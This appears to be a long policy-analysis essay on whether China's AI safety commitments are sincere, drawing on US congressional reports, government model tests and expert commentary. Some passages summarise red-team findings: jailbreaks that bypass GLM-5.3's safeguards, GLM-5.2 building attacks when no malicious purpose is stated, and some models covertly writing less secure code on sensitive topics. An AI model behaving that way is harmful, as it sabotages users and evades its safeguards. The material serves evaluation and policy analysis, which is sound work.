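
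## What security bodies have concluded

Officials responsible for American security have to plan for the possibility that Beijing would hide such an incident. Their reports on Chinese AI are harsh, but they mostly address questions other than whether China's AI safety commitments are sincere. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged China's general conduct and industrial strategy. Two House committees judged what Americans risk by depending on Chinese models, and government testers measured what the models can do. Using this work as evidence about sincerity requires a further argument.

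### The Commission's reports

The USCC came closest to a verdict on sincerity in its 2025 annual report. One chapter, *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)*, says that China tried to present itself as a responsible world leader while undermining peace. One of its key findings is that China professes commitment to free trade, development assistance and international law when it meets leaders from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but often fails to follow through.

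This is a judgement about whether China keeps its promises, but none of the chapter's key findings concerns AI. The evidence includes military manoeuvres near Taiwan, sabotage of undersea cables, exports of dual-use goods to Russia and purchases of sanctioned Iranian oil. AI appears as a military technology in the chapter's survey of the Chinese armed forces. Examples include an electronic warfare system that can suppress American radar signals as far away as Alaska, and a naval drill in May 2025 in which an AI system helped make a frigate harder to detect.

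A sceptic could still reasonably cite the chapter's record of broken promises as a reason to start with less confidence in new ones. But in most of the Commission's examples China gains something by breaking its word, whereas an AI that escaped human control in China would harm China first. The record therefore gives more reason to doubt a promise to tell Washington about incidents, which Beijing might gain from breaking, than a promise to prevent them.

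The Commission usually discusses AI as a contest for advantage. In its 2025 report, it paired AI with quantum technology and warned that whoever leads in both will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In March 2026 a research working group at the Commission took the same approach to open models, arguing in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) that they reduce the computing power factories need to use AI, so Chinese industry can accumulate valuable data without the best chips. Export controls on training chips might then not stop China from building an advantage.

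That paper is about industrial strategy, but it has an unintended implication for sincerity. If open models are worth that much to Chinese manufacturing, withholding one on safety grounds would be expensive, and therefore a credible sign of sincerity.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It makes 30 recommendations to Congress, ten of them priorities, and Radio Free Asia described its focus as AI, chips and data security. Its contents list includes two chapters on technology, one on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and one on its "bid to control the AI stack", from silicon wafers to model weights. A chapter on Latin America has "broken promises" in its title, but no chapter title mentions AI governance or safety. The titles indicate the Commission's priorities, though not every judgement in the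 text. They fit its mandate on trade and security, which would cover a Chinese safety institute only if the institute affected trade or the balance of power.

### The House investigation of open models

Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American products. They had begun their investigation in April with letters to companies. It covered the models' origins, data and training, how companies acquire them, and possible unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

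Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the committees' evidence that American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen power an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models for more than trivial use. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model repository.

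Two of their five findings could affect how analysts judge China's safety commitments, though none is about the commitments themselves. The first is that open release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", in the words of the House Homeland Security Committee report. The chairmen point out that China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described a plan to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing power help developers bear heavy losses, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

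This is good evidence that Chinese officials want foreigners to use Chinese models, and that some want to make it hard for them to stop. It is less clear how hard stopping would be. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does next. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch to another model almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen's main comparison was with the removal of Huawei's equipment from American networks, which required a $5 billion programme.

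Even if the committees are right about the strategy, a government can want dependent customers and also fear AI. The strategy matters more for judging China's priorities than its sincerity, because officials who count on foreign adoption will be reluctant to stop a popular open model that fails a safety test, even if they ordered the test sincerely.

The other relevant finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. For example, such a model might write secure code for a tester who asks for a login page, but insecure code for a customer who asks for the same page for a Uyghur charity. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because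 its tasks do not mention Uyghurs.

A developer could have planted this flaw deliberately, or it could be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid forbidden subjects. Either would worry a customer, but only deliberate sabotage would show bad faith. Still, the finding makes good results on standard tests weaker evidence of sincerity if a model behaves differently outside them. The same problem applies to American models, and China's own regulator shares this concern about safety tests.

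The committees also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to copy American models, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning about it. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as an attack on the models it copies. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns, probably with the government's awareness. A company that copies models this way has shown that it will break an American company's rules for profit, which is some reason to distrust its other promises to foreigners, but it has not shown that it is indifferent to dangerous AI. However, distillation can copy a model's abilities without the filters that its developer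 runs around it, so a company that relies on distillation has to build its own protections.

### What government testers measured

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models' capabilities and safeguards, but its published tests do not assess the developers' intentions.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. One benchmark, ExploitBench, measured how far the model got towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of an American model from four months earlier.

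The testers called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed":

| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when testers used published tricks to get around refusals |
| 10 tasks that required it to build a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated | Never refused |
| Sensitive biological questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than American models did |
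| Hidden instructions meant to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, using 31 published attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking attempts that an automated system adapted to the model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

The difference between the two hacking tests suggests that Z.ai trained the model to recognise bad intentions in a request more than dangerous work, so an attacker could get around the training by leaving out the reason for the request.

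CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers run for the public. It tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, because people who download the model would normally run it that way. This is the right comparison for measuring danger but a less fair measure of the company's effort, since Z.ai may run filters on its own service that CAISI did not test. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards. That is a better reason to criticise the company, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge.

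On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a week earlier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model was tested on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

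The models tested have improved quickly. CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. On 17 September 2026, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, which it found to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the same model and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

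The House chairmen went further and wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models from 2025. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Six months is therefore still a reasonable estimate, although the British figures support the chairmen's view that the gap has narrowed. The British and Japanese results are not evidence of whether China's safety commitments are sincere, but weak safeguards on Chinese models matter more as the models improve.

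### The release of GLM-5.3

The security evidence bears most directly on sincerity in the case of GLM-5.3. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them.

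In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed. But the House committees also report that anyone can remove most of the model's refusals for about $4,400, and CAISI had already warned that users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves.

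The delay is some evidence that Z.ai thought the danger was real, since a company that saw none would be unlikely to announce one and keep its users waiting. But Z.ai still released the model, presumably knowing that two weeks of testing could not make the safeguards permanent. This suggests that it was willing to delay the release for safety but put releasing the model first. The researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that the model also helps defenders, so Z.ai might have believed that release would do more good than harm. The case provides little evidence about the government, because nothing public indicates that a Chinese regulator reviewed the model's hacking abilities before its release.

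The chairmen's foreword mentions GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but leaves out the two-week delay. The omission is understandable in a warning to American companies, since customers face the same risk whether or not the developer waited. But the delay is one of the few facts relevant to judging good faith.

### Why their conclusions are harsher

Each of these bodies exists to find threats. The select committee presupposed the answer to the main question when it titled an April 2026 hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". It does hear other views, and at that hearing Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI. But a committee charged with finding threats has little reason to investigate whether Chinese safety work is any good.

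ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is similarly meant to give the president, the cabinet, policymakers and service members "timely, actionable intelligence". A threat assessment would be expected to cover a new Chinese weapon, but not a Chinese laboratory that tests its models carefully. If it didn't mention China's safety commitments, that would therefore be almost no evidence that the agencies think them false.

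Officials who protect a country also weigh mistakes differently from scholars. In a hypothetical case, an official thinks a Chinese promise is 60% likely to be sincere, and that wrongly trusting it would do nine times as much harm as wrongly doubting it. If wrongly doubting it does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 from trusting the promise and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from doubting it. She should plan as if the promise were false unless she is more than 90% confident that it is sincere, even though she thinks it probably is. An outsider who saw only her plan would wrongly conclude that she thinks China is lying.

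In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Officials could reasonably issue such an order without deciding whether DeepSeek cares about safety, because the agencies can use other models and would lose little from the ban even if the company turned out to be trustworthy.

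The case for working this way is strong, because a released model stays available permanently even if its developer's intentions change within a year. The House chairmen recall that another committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but that American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. They add that hackers breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Even a sincere safety pledge from DeepSeek would not have reduced the harm to those institutions.

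Some of the evidence is also secret. The House report has a classified annex and draws on classified briefings, so its conclusions may be better supported than they appear, but outsiders cannot check. Secret sources could settle more of the argument about sincerity than anything public, because what Chinese leaders say to each other about AI in private is much harder to dismiss as talk meant for an audience. If the agencies have such material, they are unlikely to publish the reassuring parts in a report about threats.

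This method can hardly detect good faith. The chairmen treat the open release of Chinese models as a way to make foreigners dependent. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and treat this as the next stage of the same strategy, when customers discover that they rely on something China can withhold. Such restrictions could be a trap, but a government worried about misuse would do roughly the same thing. If both releasing a model and withholding it count against China, then neither is evidence of its intentions, and the committees should not be made more suspicious by either.

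China's security officials reason in much the same way. The minister of state security's September essay treated American models as a threat without discussing their safeguards. When each side's threat assessors discount the other's precautions, both governments have less reason to take visible precautions. That would matter for the incident channel, where each government has to decide whether a warning from the other is honest.

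CAISI is a partial exception, because it gives every model the same kinds of test and publishes the results, including those that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. If Z.ai trains its next model to refuse to build attacks, CAISI can measure the improvement regardless of what anyone in Washington thinks of the company's motives.

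## How the verdicts changed from 2023 to 2026

The House chairmen used Huawei's history to warn Americans about DeepSeek. Much Western argument about Chinese AI safety in 2023 similarly relied on China's record in other fields, because Chinese leaders had said little in public about frontier risk and Chinese companies had not yet made any safety pledges. Some analysts, and many who joined the argument later, reached different conclusions as better evidence appeared.

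### The argument from past disasters

In May 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at CNAS, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the danger of AI accidents was greatest in China. Their article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), opens with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a flawed power station, operator mistakes and a government that bungled the crisis, at a time when people worried mainly about nuclear weapons. Drexel and Kelley feared that competition over AI could distract the world from a similar failure in China.

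They explained their reasoning more fully that summer in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. About four in five Chinese people were more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. Kelley didn't think optimism was dangerous in itself, but was alarmed by what lay behind it:

- a loose safety culture, in which the promise of a technology nearly always outweighs its risks;
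- an eagerness to try things that more cautious Americans would not;
- a long record of mishandled crises;
- "disaster amnesia", in which the state suppresses the memory of failures to avoid a public backlash, so that nobody learns from them.

Drexel's examples included Covid and He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. Kelley added that people who warned about SARS in 2002, and about HIV in blood transfusions in the 1990s, had been harassed or detained. An engineer who saw something dangerous in a Chinese AI laboratory would therefore have good reason to keep quiet. Drexel wanted the United States to monitor Chinese laboratories and restrict their access to chips, because he did not expect China to follow international norms without solid verification.

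Most of this argument is about competence and political incentives. Soviet leaders sincerely did not want a reactor to explode, but Chernobyl happened anyway. Similarly, Chinese leaders might fear an AI accident while local officials, who expect punishment for bad news, conceal the warning signs. Only one part of the argument is directly about sincerity. Kelley asked whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", because its conduct at home suggested different priorities, and Drexel added that the Chinese writers who worried about AI seemed peripheral.

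The observation about lone voices was soon out of date. By October, Yao and Xue, both prominent figures, had co-written their warning about human extinction. Kelley also doubted that Chinese attitudes would change soon, because Chinese media drew no lessons from technological failures. That point has held up better. By 2026 Party publications were drawing lessons from AI failures, but mostly American ones.

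The claim that accidents would be worst in China is hard to test. The best-known cases of AI agents breaking into real systems by late 2026 involved American models, but American companies also had the most capable ones. And if Chinese officials hide accidents, as Drexel and Kelley argued, outsiders would hear of few even if Chinese laboratories were careless. A list of Chinese disasters also can't show that China handles technology worse than other countries do without a comparison with how often similar projects go wrong elsewhere.

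### Whether to invite Beijing at all

On 9 June 2023 Sam Altman spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and called on China to help shape safety guardrails. Executives from Huawei and the voice recognition company iFlytek, both under American sanctions, also spoke at the conference. On 13 June the journalist Geoffrey Cain told a Senate subcommittee that Altman's appeal was "mind-boggling". His written testimony, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* (2023), relied mainly on what he had learned about Xinjiang. He had tracked down Uyghur defectors from Chinese intelligence who had helped build the region's surveillance systems. He described software that alerts the police when someone unfurls a banner or when a member of an ethnic minority is present.

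Cain concluded that the United States should lead the writing of global AI standards and keep its most advanced technology and investment out of China. His evidence covers how the Chinese state uses AI that it controls, so it does not establish whether the state fears AI that it cannot control. A government that relies on AI to watch its citizens has some reason to want AI to do as it is told. Cain's argument is stronger as a warning about what Beijing would put into shared rules, because a government could sincerely want to prevent catastrophes and still use the negotiations to win acceptance for its surveillance.

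That June, the same academy hosted a day-long forum on frontier safety, which Sheehan later cited as a sign of growing concern among Chinese scientists. Both Cain and Sheehan may well have been right, since Cain was looking at companies that sell to the police and Sheehan at computer scientists.

Britain had a similar dispute that autumn, when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley summit. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Neither argument depended on whether China was sincere about AI safety.

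### Sheehan and his colleagues at Carnegie

Sheehan has left the clearest record of changing his mind. In July 2023 he saw information control as the overriding goal of China's first AI rules. By August 2024 he thought China shared Western concerns about catastrophic risk, and cited scientists' warnings, technical papers and the Third Plenum. Most of this evidence was new, so he had good reason to revise his view. But he also quoted a maxim that Chinese policy advisers often repeat, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He expected safety work to grow alongside China's effort to catch up, not replace it.

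Sheehan had also said that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes would impress him more. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but without staff or a budget. In AI Frontiers that year, Elmgren, Singer and Guest called frontier safety "a secondary priority", ranking below growth. This did not contradict Sheehan's 2024 verdict that concern about safety existed. The three also warned readers not to mistake progress for a high level of concern or action.

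*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argued that policy moves between control and growth according to how strong China's leaders think the country is. According to the paper, the leaders gave priority to economic stimulus after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, they became more confident, encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster, and promised new AI laws.

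If they are right, a burst of safety language does not reliably predict what China would do under pressure. Leaders who regulate when they feel strong may stop if, for example, new chip controls leave Chinese models further behind. They could be sincere throughout and still put growth first whenever the economy or the technology disappointed them.

In 2026 writers at the Carnegie Endowment became more hopeful about talks, though not much more trusting of China. Before the May summit, Singer (2026) wrote that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the United States and China, but that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024". In July Sheehan recommended that Americans walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips. He argued that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, which nobody will put into a half-hearted concession.

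That month Sheehan also annotated Xi's speech in Shanghai line by line. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), he called the closing passage on adapting to change and preventing loss of control significantly stronger than normal. He thought Xi's words would matter partly because officials and researchers could quote them in regulatory disputes and grant applications. But he cautioned safety researchers not to read too much into Xi's call for emergency response systems. China's first technical document on generative AI emergencies had mainly covered forbidden content and, to a lesser extent, data security and tampering.

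His next revision concerned proposals to slow AI development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argued that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of the idea but had not rejected it. Their best evidence is the timing of the government's response. In June and July, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported this, but the government did not respond. The official attacks came only in September, after Amodei combined the proposal with a call to hold China back.

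The comparison suggests that Beijing objected more to what Amodei wrote about China than to slowing down. It isn't conclusive, because Amodei's plan was also more detailed than a general appeal, and ignoring an appeal doesn't show sympathy for it. Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential Chinese advisers voiced growing concern in conversation and were interested in a slowdown as one possible response. Other analysts can't check those conversations. If the report is accurate, it is the strongest sign in Carnegie's record that Chinese advisers are considering a step that would require a real sacrifice.

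### Two other verdicts from 2026

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July to test the assumption that it would never slow down. He paid his own way, though Anthropic sponsored *Nathan Goes to China*, the episode in which he reported back. He concedes at the start that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the gap and that the comparison would look much more muddled without them. This is a useful reminder that weak safeguards are not peculiar to China, but he removes the two best companies from the American side only. A fairer comparison would also leave out the two best Chinese companies.

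He reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, while SemiAnalysis found them for only 3.6% of releases. Both can be true, because a company that has published an evaluation for just one of its fifty models is included in the five, but its other 49 models lower the percentage of releases.

Labenz's most important precedent is from 2023, when regulators kept Chinese companies from launching ChatGPT competitors for roughly six months while officials wrote standards. The delay contradicts the claim that China would never slow its own AI industry. But the standards mostly covered content, so the delay is a weak precedent for how China would handle frontier risk.

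He also found a reason why Chinese officials might sincerely want safety and still allow dangerous models to spread. They believe they can remove an open model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud providers and delisting it. No other government could do this, so the release would be permanent everywhere else. Officials who think this way may worry about AI but not much about what Chinese models do to foreigners.

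Labenz's guess about the broken Seoul promises is less persuasive. He suggests that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would be overstepping if they published their own. But Zhipu signed voluntarily in Seoul, and by December Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks.

In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist who calls herself a sceptic, cited Tencent's report as one of several signs that Chinese companies were becoming more serious about safety. She also mentioned that Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Alibaba had kept its most powerful model closed. Alibaba's decision is the weakest example because the motive may have been commercial. Kendra Schaefer had pointed out in the DigiChina forum in July that frontier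 models are expensive to train and closed ones bring in more revenue. A commercial motive is a less likely explanation for Tencent's outside evaluations, which could have produced embarrassing results. Thorbecke still doubted that the recent changes would be enough.

### What a dozen experts told Derek Thompson

In September 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen specialists to test an argument he kept hearing. The argument was that America must slow down AI development but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson (2026) observed in *How China Thinks About AI* that people who made this argument often began by admitting they were not China experts.

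Several of Thompson's sources agreed that Americans and Chinese think about AI differently. Sheehan said that Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, whereas Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, found that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People in Silicon Valley are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, traced the American view partly to the science fiction that AI developers read when they were young.

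These differences make some Western tests of sincere concern unreliable. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did. An analyst who judged sincerity by such conversations would have overlooked the professor's publications.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics disagreed with the usual account of Chinese companies and called himself an outlier. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal and that other companies discuss self-improving AI on earnings calls. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting also showed that DeepSeek's founder was committed to AGI. Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right, because Sheehan was describing the political leadership rather than companies.

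The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, disagrees with Sheehan more directly. In an October 2025 analysis, it calls AGI a top-priority Party project and cites the government's AI+ plan as evidence. Sheehan sees the same plan as proof that Beijing wants AI in factories and laboratories. The plan's best-known targets are for adopting agents and smart devices, which supports Sheehan's reading, although a government can pursue both AGI and adoption.

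The dispute over AGI matters for sincerity because people who don't expect AGI soon have little reason to make sacrifices to control it. If Chorzempa is right, the companies do have a reason. But he also thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can let American laboratories solve the hard problems of alignment and security, then borrow the solutions. A company could therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI and still plan to rely on others to prevent it.

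Sheehan also told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This is another reason to treat a country's refusal to slow down as weak evidence of whether its safety commitments are sincere. Sheehan doubted Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage over the United States, and said that specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept.

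### Whether the verdicts converged

The table labels the four claims about sincerity as belief (the risk is real), intention (China will act on it), priority (safety comes before competing goals) and capacity (the state can do what it intends).

| Assessor | Date | Verdict | Main evidence | Claim at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel and Kelley, CNAS | May 2023 | AI accidents are likeliest in China | Past disasters and cover-ups | Capacity and priority |
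| Cain | June 2023 | Do not ask Beijing to shape the rules | Surveillance in Xinjiang | None directly |
| Sheehan | August 2024 | China shares concerns about catastrophic risk | Scientists, papers, Third Plenum | Belief |
| Elmgren, Singer and Guest, AI Frontiers | 2025 | Safety is secondary to growth | CnAISDA's limited role | Priority |
| Colville | Late 2025 | China first, not safety first | Party texts, weak safeguards | Priority |
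| Lee | September 2026 | The real debate is control against speed | Minister of state security's essay | Priority |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | November 2026 | Sceptical of a slowdown, but not opposed outright | Chinese media, private conversations | Intention |
| Thorbecke | December 2026 | Companies are more serious, but probably not enough | New tests and disclosures | Intention |

Different people wrote most of these verdicts, so the table does not show a single group becoming more optimistic. The verdicts also differ less than the headlines suggest. Lee, who writes for an organisation that wants America to stay ahead, accepts that Chinese companies' safety work is real. Colville accepts that some scientists are sincere. Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who are more sympathetic to CnAISDA, agree with Lee and Colville that safety is not China's first priority.

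In a September 2026 column that Jewish World Review carried, Thorbecke wrote that the challenge was no longer to convince China to take the risks seriously, but to persuade its officials that AI safety was not another name for holding China back. This fairly describes the scientists and the people who drafted the safety framework, but it is too confident about the top leadership, since two months earlier Arcesati had still found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment as Western researchers understand it. Lee also found little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there favoured restraint.

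Specialists have largely moved from arguing about whether anyone in China cares about AI safety to arguing about which risks Chinese leaders have in mind and what they would do about them. Non-specialists still ask the first question, as Thompson and Labenz both found.

### What caused the changes

China's reputation improved partly because analysts compared it with the United States. Labenz compared Xi's speech with what Vice President Vance had said in Europe and found Xi more hawkish on safety. That contrast is no reason to think Xi more sincere, because his speech would have been the same if Vance had never spoken. After the September summit, Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blamed Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action, so treating the summit as China's failure alone would judge China too harshly.

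American policy also affected how much outsiders could learn about Chinese safety work. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of CnAISDA's founders, on a trade blacklist. Elmgren, Singer and Guest expected this to discourage even the exchanges that remained legal. Fewer exchanges would leave Western analysts with less evidence of safety work, even if the amount of work didn't change.

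Progress in AI is harder to separate from China's conduct, because it influenced that conduct. Xiaomeng Lu argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large models as a distant problem when their country's models lagged, and paid more attention as the models approached the frontier. Sincere concern would grow in this way, because the danger was growing too. But Lu also noted that a country near the frontier has more to gain from reassuring foreigners.

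Xi warned Chinese audiences about AI risks before he warned foreigners, which is some evidence that he was motivated by fear rather than reputation. In state media's summary of a 2025 Politburo session, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for laws and monitoring of AI risks. According to Arcesati, he raised loss of control at another session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies generally. On 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai conference, he spoke to China's scientists, and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as having shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The evidence is weak because state media published these domestic warnings and foreigners could read them.

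The company disclosures that impressed Thorbecke are the clearest case of changed Chinese conduct, but foreign pressure may partly explain them. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of its newest model after British and American government testers had published results on the previous one, and during a year in which House committees were investigating American companies that used its models. Moonshot gave up revenue by doing this, since some customers would have paid for those abilities, but it is much less certain that it would have done so without foreign scrutiny.
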